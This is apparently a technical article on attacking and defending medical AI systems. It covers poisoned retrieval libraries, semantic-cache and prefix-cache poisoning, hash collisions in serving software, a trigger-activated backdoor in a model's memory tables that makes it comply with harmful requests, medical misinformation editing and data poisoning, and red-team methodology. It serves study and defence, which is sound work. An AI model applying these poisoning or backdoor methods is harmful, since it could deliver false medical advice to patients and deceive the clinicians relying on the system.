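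The false information is in the report attached to each planted image. Yang and colleagues found that language models tend to correct or reject obvious medical errors, so M3Att uses errors on which physicians might disagree. A planted report might describe a severe finding as moderate, name a different disease that looks similar on the scan, or recommend a follow-up in six months instead of an immediate CT scan.

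The table shows how the attack affected GPT-4o on true-or-false questions about two collections of chest X-rays. The attack used CLIP, a widely used search model. The figures for a clean library are averages over the search models tested.

| What GPT-4o could consult | Correct on IU-XRay | Correct on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 67.36% | 24.00% |
| Clean library | 89.64% | 37.84% |
| Library poisoned by M3Att | 77.88% | 36.78% |

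On IU-XRay, poisoning lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, roughly half of the gain from the library. GPT-4o still did better with the poisoned library than with none. The MIMIC-CXR result is hard to interpret because random guessing should get about half of true-or-false questions right. Average accuracy also understates the danger, since M3Att's errors are designed to look plausible and some would delay urgent treatment.

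Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, summarizes the paper in *Query-Agnostic Poisoning of Medical Multimodal RAG* and gives a retrieval success rate of 75.87% on IU-XRay, counting the top five results. If that is right, planted entries were retrieved far more often than they changed an answer, probably because the genuine reports retrieved with them outweighed them. Promptfoo also cites a case study in which the share of planted entries reaching the top five rose only from 0.01% to 5%. A tester should therefore report separately how often the search finds a planted entry and how often the answer becomes wrong.

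### What an index can reveal about patients

Preparing a poisoning attack can also breach patients' privacy. In PADHASH, the attacker queries the target's database to obtain images, and Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker can sample a medical library in the same way. In a hospital, each result could be a patient's scan or report. Limiting the number of searches per account would protect patients' privacy and make the poisoning harder to prepare.

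Someone who steals the index gets the codes or embeddings directly. A 32-bit hash code is only four bytes, far too few to reconstruct an X-ray. But if developers trained the network to give images of the same disease similar codes, the code gives some information about the diagnosis. A thief with a copy of the network could hash public X-rays with known diagnoses and see which stored codes are close to theirs. If the index links codes to patients' names, this gives a probable diagnosis for each patient, though its reliability depends on how well the codes separate diseases.

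A thief who has a copy of someone's scan could also compute its hash code and look for it in the index. An exact match would suggest that the person is a patient there, though with short codes, many other scans would share the same code.

Embeddings can hold far more information than hash codes. An embedding of 768 numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,536 bytes, about as much as a 250-word note. This doesn't prove that anyone could recover the note from the embedding, but a hospital shouldn't treat an index of embeddings as anonymous. It is safer to protect the index like the records themselves.

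### Defences and their costs

The best-measured defence for hashing is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data and train the network to give them the right codes. The next table shows Yuan and colleagues' results for their version against SDHA, an untargeted attack from 2021, again with 32-bit codes.

| Photo collection | Normal queries: MAP before defence | Normal queries: MAP after defence | Attacked queries: MAP before defence | Attacked queries: MAP after defence |
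|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 82.28% | 73.49% | 19.37% | 40.52% |
| NUS-WIDE | 77.47% | 60.51% | 12.98% | 52.15% |
| MS-COCO | 57.41% | 49.41% | 12.38% | 35.07% |

Yuan and colleagues describe the loss on normal queries as slight, but on NUS-WIDE it is 17 percentage points. On these figures, the defended system has the higher average MAP only if attackers manipulate more than about 26% to 30% of all searches, which no hospital should expect. An average isn't the right measure when one manipulated search could harm a patient. Still, a hospital using the defence would accept worse results for every patient to partly protect a few.

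The protection also varies with the attack and the dataset. Against Yuan and colleagues' own targeted attack, adversarial training reduced t-MAP from 73.99% to 39.40% on NUS-WIDE, but only from 88.90% to 76.51% on FLICKR-25K. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier form of adversarial training on FLICKR-25K and found that MAP was 54.56% under an older attack but 33.80% under PgA.

Anomaly detection looks for suspicious queries without changing the network. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) combines three indicators of manipulation. The first is the Hamming distance between the query and its top results, which can be unusually large if an attack has pushed the query's code into an empty region. The second is how much information the network's outputs lose when the program reduces them to plus or minus signs. The third comes from removing noise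 from the image. The paper reports detection rates 2–23% better than earlier methods on four datasets, with little extra computing.

A hospital would also need to know how often the detector flags legitimate queries. At 1,000 searches a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means ten interruptions a day, and staff may soon ignore them. This kind of detection is unlikely to stop PADHASH, because the query in that attack is an ordinary, unaltered image.

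Filters have done little so far to protect document libraries. Promptfoo reports that M3Att's retrieval success rate was between 57.89% and 75.87% with various filters in place, so the best filter stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks and the worst stopped none. Promptfoo recommends strictly controlling who may add entries, checking each entry's origin, reviewing it before it goes in, and keeping a permanent record of every change. It gives no measurements to support this advice, but the reasoning is sound because M3Att can't work unless the attacker gets entries into the library.

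Write controls are harder to apply to some collections than to others. A hospital changes its guidelines rarely enough for a pharmacist or senior physician to approve each new document. Its X-ray archive may take in hundreds of images a day, some from outside practices, and nobody can inspect each one for changes designed to be invisible. The hospital could instead keep outside images out of the search index until one of its own radiologists has written a report on them. That would stop an outsider from supplying a false report with an altered image, but the index would be smaller and less current. It wouldn't stop an insider, or an attack such as Medusa or PgA that changes only the query.

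Promptfoo also suggests watching for new entries that turn up in many unrelated searches. This is well suited to detecting M3Att, because an entry planted to match unknown queries has to match a lot of them. But an attacker who wants to corrupt the answer to one question about one drug can plant an entry that almost never appears in other searches, which this monitoring would probably miss.

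## How can caches and hashed memory tables be corrupted?

An attacker who gets a false answer into the hospital assistant's semantic cache can mislead a physician even if every document in the guideline library is genuine. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, consider this more serious than a poisoned library. A language model processes a retrieved document before answering and may reject an obvious error, whereas a typical cache sends the stored answer straight to the user.

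### Why a semantic cache can't use a secure hash

Security software relies on cryptographic hash functions, in which changing one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of 50%. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. It makes collisions very hard to find, because an input that is almost right gives a code no closer to the target than any other input.

A semantic cache should give the same stored answer to "When should we repeat the CT for a 7 mm nodule?" and "How soon is the next scan due for a 7 mm nodule?" It therefore can't use a cryptographic hash, which would give the two questions unrelated codes. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cache's keys as fuzzy hashes. These need locality, which means that similar questions get similar keys. Locality also helps an attacker, because each small change in wording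 moves the key a little, and a program can keep the changes that bring it closer to the target.

Caches use one of two rules to match questions with embeddings k₁ and k₂:

- threshold: a match if sim(k₁, k₂) ≥ τ
- locality-sensitive hashing: a match if ℓ(k₁) = ℓ(k₂)

In the first rule, sim is usually cosine similarity and τ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. In the second, ℓ divides the embedding space with random planes and records one bit per plane to show which side the embedding is on. The chance that a random plane separates two embeddings is the angle between them divided by 180°. With eight planes, two embeddings 18° apart have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of sharing all eight bits, and two at right angles have a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸). Adding planes reduces false matches but also misses more true ones.

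Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of hits that are wrong:

Pr(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − s/h

Here h is the share of questions that hit a cached answer, and s is the share that the answer suits. Suppose h is 40% and s is 30%. Even if every question the answer suits is a hit, the other 10% of questions get a wrong answer, so at least a quarter of the hits are wrong (1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25).

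The bound is useful only when h is larger than s. If only 20% of questions hit the cache under a stricter threshold, the formula would give a negative number, which rules nothing out. The bound proves that a loose enough cache must make mistakes, but not that an attacker can break every cache; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

### Attacks on semantic caches

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested an attack that corrupts a cache without editing it directly. The attacker sends a malicious request with added text, which a program chooses to bring the request's embedding close to that of a victim's question. The cache stores the answer and later returns it when the victim asks the question.

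The team used 50 ordinary questions from a public collection and a set of 4,185 malicious instructions. On average, about 86% of the victims' questions hit the planted entry, and about 82% got an answer that showed the injected behaviour. Neither happened without an attack. This version of the attack checks every attempt on the real cache, which is slow and conspicuous. A version that checked mostly on a substitute had only slightly lower hit rates, at 80% to 83%.

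Keeping the embedding model secret offers only partial protection. The hit rate was 92% to 94% when the attacker prepared the text with the same embedding model as the target, and 50% to 87% with a different one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues presented a simpler attack in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The attacker, who needs only an ordinary user account, sends requests that resemble the target question but include material that leads the model to a false answer. The table compares this attack with the slower version of the first.

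| Cache | Collision attack: questions that hit the planted entry | Poisoning attack: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache (open source) | 86.9% | 88% |
| AWS | 80.6% | 82% |
| Microsoft Azure | 88.3% | 89% |
| Alibaba | not tested | 87% |

The teams measured success differently, so the small differences between the columns mean little. But both found that widely used caches offer little protection. GPTCache's default similarity threshold is 0.8, and the poisoned requests averaged 0.87 when the attacker didn't know the embedding model and 0.94 when they did. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would probably stop many attackers who don't know the model and fewer who do, but the cache would also miss more genuine rewordings. The attack worked about as well on GPTCache, which rechecks its best candidates with a second, more accurate model, as on the cloud services, which don't.

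These experiments didn't attack a medical system. Wu, Wang and colleagues include a medical question only as an illustration: a parent asks whether a child can take aspirin, and the cache replies that a low dose is safe. (Doctors generally avoid aspirin in children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.)

In the most serious demonstration by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker planted an answer in the cache that contained an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked a trading agent about market news, the cache returned the planted answer and the agent sold the shares from that user's account. A medical agent could fail in the same way if its cache stored actions as well as text. A hospital can avoid this particular danger by never caching actions.

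The attacker also has to share a cache with the victim. If only one hospital uses the cache, the attacker must be on staff or have a stolen password. If a supplier serves several hospitals or the public from one cache, far more people could plant an answer.

How long a false answer stays in the cache depends on the settings. GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries by default and can delete the oldest first, so in a hospital that adds 100 new questions a day, a false answer would last about ten days. Alibaba deletes entries after ten seconds by default, so the attacker would have to keep replanting the answer.

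### Defences for semantic caches

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from poisoning another's answers, but it also removes most of the benefit of caching, because one person rarely asks nearly the same question twice. A separate cache for each hospital is a reasonable compromise, though it doesn't stop attacks by insiders. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried adding secret text to every question before computing its embedding. This lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked.

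A cache can also give wrong answers when nobody attacks it. A question about a nodule in a heavy smoker and one about a nodule in someone who has never smoked might differ by only a few words, but the right follow-up may be different. If the embedding loses this distinction, no matching rule that uses only embeddings can recover it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore go back to the text of the stored question and calculate what they call the deletion gain:

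DG(k, q) = max over s of sim(s, q) − sim(k, q)

Here k is the stored question, q is the new one, and s is any version of k with some text deleted. If deleting some text makes the stored question more similar to the new one, an attacker may have added that text. A second check tests for signs that the deleted text influenced the stored answer, so that harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" don't cause a rejection.

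In tests on about 2,400 poisoned entries, the method blocked 82.0% to 98.2%, depending on the type of attack, while rejecting 5% of legitimate hits. It added at most 0.11 milliseconds per hit. A false alarm does little harm, because the language model just answers the question again.

The method assumes that everything the attacker wrote is in the stored question, so it can't catch a cached answer that came from a false guideline. In that case, the stored question contains nothing suspicious to delete. A hospital needs a record of which documents each cached answer used so that it can clear the affected answers when it withdraws a document.

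*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer instead. A small model drafts the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a fresh answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar to the draft. This reduced the attack hit rate to near zero and kept more than 90% of legitimate hits. The security proof assumes that a malicious answer differs substantially in meaning from the right one and that the difference shows early. As Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out, a wrong answer with similar wording can pass. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where "repeat the scan in three months" and "repeat the scan in twelve months" differ by one word.

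### Exact caches in serving software

The software that runs a language model also has caches. Some reuse earlier work only when two inputs are identical, so they don't need locality and can use cryptographic hashes. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, also presented at NDSS in 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues found that several widely used programs either didn't use such hashes or gave them incomplete data.

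Attackers can corrupt the prefix cache, for example, which stores the model's calculations for the beginning of a prompt. The beginning often contains the developer's standing instructions, which are the same for every user. Several programs, including vLLM, identified these beginnings with fast hash functions that weren't designed to resist attack. Researchers found a collision, where two different beginnings have the same hash, in about 30 minutes on two processor cores. They then injected their own standing instructions into the vLLM service, and every attempt hit the cache. Each successful attack cost much less than a dollar.

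To recognise a repeated image, vLLM hashed its pixel data but left out its dimensions and colour palette. The same 12 pixel values can form a picture three pixels wide or one four pixels wide. In a palette image, each pixel is a number that refers to a table of colours, so someone can change the picture by changing only the table. Two different images could therefore get the same key, and the model would receive the stored representation of the wrong one. A secure hash function didn't help, because the hashed data were identical.

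Wu, Ying and colleagues used this flaw to deceive an automated image reviewer, not a medical system. In a hospital, the same flaw could cause the model to assess a different image from the one on the physician's screen.

Unlike the weakness in semantic caches, these flaws can be fixed without giving up the cache. The program has to hash everything that affects what the input means, use a cryptographic hash function, and keep different customers' keys separate. The developers of vLLM and AIBrix have fixed the flaws the team reported, and the developers of SGLang, rtp-llm and LMDeploy have acknowledged theirs. A hospital that runs its own model may still be using an older, unpatched version of this software.

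### How Engram looks up stored knowledge

Hashing can also be part of the language model itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a design from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An ordinary language model uses several layers of calculation to recognise a familiar name or phrase, whereas Engram looks it up in a large table of learned numbers.

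At each position in the text, Engram takes the last few tokens, such as the last two and the last three. It first merges trivial variants, such as capitalised and uncapitalised forms, and then hashes each sequence to find a row:

e = E[φ(g)]

Here g is the token sequence, φ is the hash function, E is the table and e is the row. If "myasthenia gravis" were two tokens, Engram would look up the same rows for it in every sentence. Two phrases can share a row by accident, so Engram uses several tables with different hash functions and joins the results. Two phrases have about a 1 in 8,191 chance of sharing a row in a table with 8,191 rows, and about a 1 in 67 million chance of sharing a row in both of two such tables.

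The same phrase can mean different things in different contexts, so a gate controls how much of the retrieved information the model uses:

α = σ(h·k/√d)

The vector h represents the context so far, k is calculated from the retrieved row, and both are normalised. The number of dimensions is d, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Engram also calculates a vector v from the row and, apart from some smoothing, adds α times v to the model's calculation. If the row doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the row has little effect.

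The token sequence alone determines which rows the model will look up, so a computer can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory, which is cheaper than graphics card memory. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

At least two released models use such tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram and that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar design named Per-Layer Embedding. The DeepSeek tables take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model file. When the researchers set the tables to zero, accuracy on questions about little-known people and works fell by 36.8 percentage points, more than two thirds of the model's score. The model still gave well-formed answers, but with wrong facts.

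The gate was largest for rare names and small for common words. The model probably also relies on the tables for rare diseases and new drugs, though the study didn't test medical terms. If so, damage to the tables could harm answers about unusual conditions more than answers about common ones, and a test made up mostly of common conditions could miss the damage.

### A backdoor in the memory tables

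*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in this part of a model. The attacker changes the contents of the rows that a chosen trigger phrase retrieves, the parameters that process those rows, or both, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The attack doesn't rely on accidental collisions.

The team first tested this on a model with 14.2 million parameters that sorted short sequences into five categories. The model chose the attacker's category in 96.6% of cases with the trigger and 0.1% of otherwise identical cases without it. Its ordinary accuracy was 99.6%. Closing the gates over the trigger cut the attack success rate to 0.32%, which is strong evidence that the backdoor works through the memory tables.

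They then modified Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They changed only 0.019% of the parameters and none of the memory table's rows. The results table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to requests from two standard collections.

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
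| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Modified, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Modified, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The effect of the trigger is far too large to be chance. The evidence that the backdoor stays inactive without the trigger is less precise, since zero harmful answers to 50 requests is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. When the team added an Engram module to an older DeepSeek model, that model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of requests even without the trigger, and to 79.5% with it. None of these experiments tried to make a model give false medical advice.

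The attacker needs write access to the model file, for instance through a compromised download site or the supplier's build process, and can't do any of this by typing into a chat window. Fogel and colleagues argue that hospitals and companies might guard separately stored memory tables less carefully than the rest of the model, which seems plausible for Engram. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, however, the tables are part of the main model files, so someone who can modify them could probably modify the rest of the model too. In that case, the main advantage of attacking the memory is that checks covering only the other parameters would miss the change.

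Fogel and colleagues offer an integrity check that covers every model file, including any separate memory tables. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, the hospital's software verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes, and blocks the model from loading if a file is missing, added or altered. The avalanche effect helps here, because even a tiny change to a file gives a completely different hash. In a test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the check accepted the original and rejected the modified version. Checking only the table rows would have missed the attack, because the team hadn't changed any rows.

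The check can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, a stolen signing key, or changes made in memory after loading. Compressing a model or converting it to another format changes the hashes, so whoever does this has to issue a new signed list. Many suppliers may not provide any signed list. A May 2026 review, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, found that public model repositories still lack strong signing, records of origin and automated checks for backdoors. It also warns about malicious adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, so the signed list should cover adapters too.

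### Edited and poisoned medical models

The evidence from medicine is older and concerns language models without hashed tables. Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false medical facts into openly available models by editing about 1.1% of the weights (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, October 2024). They tested 1,025 false statements. After an edit, the model became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, even when they reworded the sentence.

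The edits didn't change the models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. This makes the attack hard to notice, but perplexity is a weak test of medical knowledge. An edited fact is easier to find than a backdoor because it needs no trigger. Anyone who asks about the affected drug may see the error, but a tester doesn't know which drug that is. The researchers also altered Llama-3 8B with 1,048 false statements based on medical licensing questions, and 36.0% of its answers changed. This isn't the attack's success rate, because a changed answer may not be the one the attacker wanted.

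An attacker without access to the model file could try to corrupt the training data instead. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, February 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. In one test with vaccine misinformation, the researchers generated 2,000 false articles for US$5, and harmful content increased by a modest 4.8%, according to their figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

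Alber and colleagues also checked models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct, implies that about one alarm in five was false.

Later research suggests that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Larger models therefore aren't safer merely because they are trained on more clean data. The experiments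 stopped at 13 billion parameters, so they don't establish whether this holds for today's largest models.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) applies the same number to medical data. If 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 records and one hospital's records include 250 poisoned ones, 0.025% of the total is poisoned. The paper describes this share as invisible to statistical checks for unusual data. That conclusion comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the records are pooled before they are checked. Checking each hospital separately would give a better chance of finding the poisoned records, because they make up 1.25% of that hospital's contribution.

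### What a tester should check

The cache tests need only user accounts and harmless test entries, but the others require cooperation from the hospital or supplier.

| Weakness | What to check |
|---|---|
| Shared semantic cache | Whether an answer stored from one account can reach another account, department or hospital |
| Loose matching | How often the cache confuses similar questions that need different answers, such as a dose for an adult and a dose for a child |
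| Answers from withdrawn documents | Whether the assistant still gives an answer after the hospital deletes the test document behind it |
| Flawed keys in serving software | Whether the installed version includes the published fixes, and whether images with the same pixel data but different dimensions or palettes get different keys |
| Altered model files | Whether the system refuses to load a copy with one changed byte in any model file, memory table or adapter |
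| Edited facts | Whether doses and contraindications agree with a trusted drug database, including those for rarely used drugs |
| Poisoned training data | Whether the supplier can show where the data came from and checked each contributor separately |

The result of the second check depends on the threshold, so testers should use the one the hospital uses. They should also report wrong hits as a share of all hits. If 50 of 1,000 questions hit the cache and 5 of those get a wrong answer, one hit in ten is wrong, even though only 0.5% of all questions are affected.

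For backdoors, the file check matters more than any number of test questions. The small BadEngram model had a six-token trigger and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, which allows 10¹⁸ possible six-token sequences. At a million attempts per second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years. A tester who sees no suspicious behaviour therefore can't conclude that a model has no backdoor. If the supplier can't provide a signed list of hashes, the tester should report that the model's origin is unverified, however well it performs.

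## How does a red team run a test and measure the result?

A red team can't try every possible attack on the hospital assistant, so it first decides which attackers to imitate and what would count as success for each.

### Threat model and scope

Suppose the team chooses three attackers. A patient can edit a referral letter or an X-ray file before it arrives, knows nothing about the software, and wants an earlier scan than the guideline supports. An employee can upload guidelines and ask questions, knows which search model the assistant uses, and wants the assistant to recommend too long a wait. A technician at the supplier has the same aim as the employee and can alter the model file before the hospital installs it.

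Before testing, the team writes down what counts as a successful attack. For the employee, an attack might succeed if the assistant recommends a repeat scan of a suspicious lung nodule at least three months later than the hospital's guideline specifies. Without such a definition, testers can count any odd reply as a success or dismiss an alarming one as harmless.

The scope allows the team to attack the letter reader, question box, cache, guideline library, X-ray search and model file. It excludes the live patient record and anything the supplier shares with other hospitals. It also fixes the settings, because a result applies only to the combination of settings that the team tested. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a study of clinical language models, notes that most safety benchmarks cover a single base model in a single deployment mode. A supplier's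 published score may therefore come from a set-up that the hospital doesn't use.

The team needs technical members, who can work out how to place a document near a common question, and medical members, who know which wrong answers would hurt someone. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested ChatGPT, and six medically trained reviewers then checked the responses again.

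### Building an isolated copy

The team attacks a copy of the assistant, not the one that physicians are using. The copy needs its own cache, search index and guideline library. If it shared the live cache, a false answer planted during the test could reach a real physician.

The copy also has to be isolated from other systems. A hospital network may connect infusion pumps, scanners and laboratory systems, and may link to pharmacies and other hospitals. A test attack that escaped from the copy could disrupt any of them.

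The network itself should block the copy from reaching these systems, because telling the testing software to stay within scope isn't enough. Before the first attack, the team should confirm that the block works, give the copy passwords that are valid nowhere else, and make sure someone who can shut everything down is watching. These precautions matter most when an AI agent chooses the attacks, since nobody has read them in advance.

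The team can test the copy without real patient records. In *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security*, Wang, Zhang and Yagemann (2025) propose using records with fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers, and with diagnoses and medicines drawn from public health statistics. The team can easily detect leaks because it knows exactly which invented details to search for. Wang, Zhang and Yagemann report no test results and acknowledge that invented records lack the complexity of real notes.

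A copy is useful only if it matches the live system, so the team should compare the two systems' model versions, file hashes, cache thresholds and search settings before and after the test.

### Choosing attacks for each part

The team then matches its attacks to the parts of the assistant. Many tests of language models use only prompts, and the last column of the table shows what a prompt-only test would find.

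| Part | What the team changes | What it measures | What a prompt-only test would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and question box | The wording | How often the reply follows the attack | Most of the same failures |
| X-ray search | The new image, or entries in the archive | How often the search returns wrong or planted cases | Nothing, because the wording is normal |
| Guideline library | One added document | How often the search finds it, and how often the answer changes | Answers from a clean library |
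| Semantic cache | An answer stored from another account | How often a second user receives it | Answers from a clean cache |
| Model file | One byte in a copy of the file | Whether the assistant refuses to load it | Normal behaviour |

Only the first row belongs to the input layer. In the other rows, the attacker has changed something before the physician asks an ordinary question, so a tester who only types hostile questions doesn't test for these attacks. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues built a test for this kind of attack in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, giving clinical models sham guidelines through a tool instead of altering the prompt.

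A cache can also distort a prompt-only test. If the team sends the same hostile question 300 times, the cache may return the first reply to the other 299 requests, so the team would have tested the language model only once. The team should run the prompts with the cache off to test the model, and with the cache on to test what users would receive.

For attacks on the library, the team should count each stage separately. Suppose it plants one false guideline and asks 200 relevant questions. The search finds the guideline 120 times, the answer changes 48 times, and clinicians judge 30 of the changed answers seriously harmful. The overall attack success rate is 15% (30 of 200), but the team can use the separate counts to decide where to intervene. Here the search finds the guideline 60% of the time, so controlling who can add documents would probably help more than giving the model another warning.

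Some attacks cause visible damage only over time. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a simulated clinic with 1,000 synthetic patients, in which administrative AI systems pass their outputs to one another. A single 10% distortion without feedback produced a total error of 0.39, close enough to the 0.31 from accidental drift that staff could easily mistake it for noise. A 1% distortion over 100 feedback cycles produced a total error of 2.94. This is a preprint about a simulation, so the sizes of these errors depend heavily on its assumptions. But the result is a good reason to leave at least one planted item in place for several simulated weeks instead of checking only the next answer.

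### DAS, an automated red team

Writing attacks by hand is slow, and software can do much of it. Pan, Jian and colleagues describe a framework called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic) in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Nature Health, July 2026). They used it on 15 language models, and on a sixteenth in one part of the study.

In its main test, DAS starts with a medical exam question that the model has answered correctly. An attacking agent changes the question using one or more of six tools. For example, it can add an irrelevant story, suggest that colleagues favour a wrong answer, replace a measurement with an impossible value, or ask which treatment is *not* the best. If the model still answers correctly, the agent tries another change or combination, for up to five rounds. Other agents disguise requests for private data, or alter a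 patient's background, language or mood. Language models judge the replies that have no fixed correct answer.

| Test | Attack | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 exam questions per model, all answered correctly at first | Up to five rounds of changes | 94% (median) |
| 192 open-ended health cases, six best models only | One targeted change | 76% |
| 81 privacy scenarios | None | 86% |
| The same scenarios, with a warning to follow privacy law | None | 67% |
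| 415 questions on bias | One sentence encouraging a biased decision | 81% |
| 131 questions likely to cause false statements | None | 74% |

These figures measure different things. The 86% for privacy came from direct requests, although Pan and colleagues write in their discussion that their agents elicited the leaks. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the Munich research institute MCML, points out that the test for false statements didn't involve attacks either. In the bias test, a failure means only that the model's usual answer changed, and the new answer isn't necessarily dangerous.

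The model o4-mini did best on the exam questions but failed on 69% of them. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, and their developers have since released successors, so these failure rates are weak evidence about a system that a hospital might buy now.

DAS also tests models in isolation, using text. It has no guideline library, cache or image search to attack, so a hospital that used it would still have to run the tests in the last four rows of the earlier table.

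### Whether the attacks are realistic

The most effective single change to the exam questions was asking what is *not* the right answer, which caused failures in 60% of cases on average. Physicians rarely ask questions that way. In the study's preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Pan's team ranks its attacks by clinical plausibility and puts this one in the lowest group, with typing errors and false information from patients in the highest. The team argues that a model which fails the inverted question hasn't understood the medicine. Even if that's right, a hospital can't use the 60% to estimate the risk to its patients.

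In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in routine clinical work. Three were mixed and 19 were implausible, 15 of them because the test was designed to deceive the model. The implausible group includes the DAS preprint and Clusmann and colleagues' study of instructions hidden in scans. The review lists no expert involvement in DAS, but the published version of DAS reports that physicians checked samples of the altered questions. The physicians judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, 97% of those with impossible values, and 86% of those with extra answer choices, so some of the apparent failures may be faults in the test.

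Chang and colleagues' standard suits tests of everyday reliability better than security tests, because an attacker sets out to deceive the system. They acknowledge that the two kinds of test measure different things and want both. A red team could instead ask whether the attacker in the threat model could get the content into the system, and whether a physician might act on the result. Text hidden in a referral letter would be a valid test because a patient can edit the letter, but the inverted exam question would not, because physicians write their own questions.

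### Grading the harm

A reply that follows the attacker's instruction isn't always dangerous. Wang, Zhang and Yagemann score replies from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (complete compliance) and count a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. This scale works when the user is the attacker and the assistant should refuse. But when an honest physician asks a reasonable question and the attack is in a guideline, the assistant should answer, so clinicians instead have to grade how much harm the answer could do.

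In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in which nobody attacked the system, an expert panel graded 1,000 outputs on a five-level safety scale and still judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A red team therefore needs control runs without attacks, or it will attribute ordinary errors to the attack. The graders shouldn't know which answers came from attacked runs.

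Two clinicians should grade each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the DAS privacy test, two physicians agreed on 196 of 200 replies, or 98%. They would have agreed on about 58% by chance, so κ is (0.98 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.95. This figure measures agreement between the two physicians, though Pan and colleagues cite it as evidence that their automated judge is reliable. The judge matched the physicians' final verdict on 93.0% of replies. On the open-ended health questions, a different judge matched the physicians' verdict on 95.9%, and the detector of false statements was right in 81.9% of cases.

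Testers can correct a failure rate for a judge's known errors:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. For the detector of false statements, sensitivity was 83.2%, and the reported accuracy implies a specificity of about 80.6%. The averages for proprietary and open-source models imply that the detector flagged 66.6% of answers. Applying the formula to these three figures gives 74%, the average that Pan and colleagues report.

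A judge with an error rate of 7% is accurate enough to show that a model leaks private data most of the time, but not to show that a system is safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge misjudges 7% of the harmful answers and 7% of the harmless ones. It would flag about nine harmful answers and 69 harmless ones. Clinicians could read those 78 instead of all 1,000. They should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, because otherwise nobody would notice the harmful ones it missed.

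The judge's mistakes may also follow a pattern. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios and had people check about 10% of the replies, including all the high-risk ones. The automated judge tended to overrate replies that sounded caring but left out a necessary safety step, for example when a patient had chest pain or suicidal thoughts. All the researchers work for the company John Snow Labs. Their judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested and came second, so its score deserves some caution.

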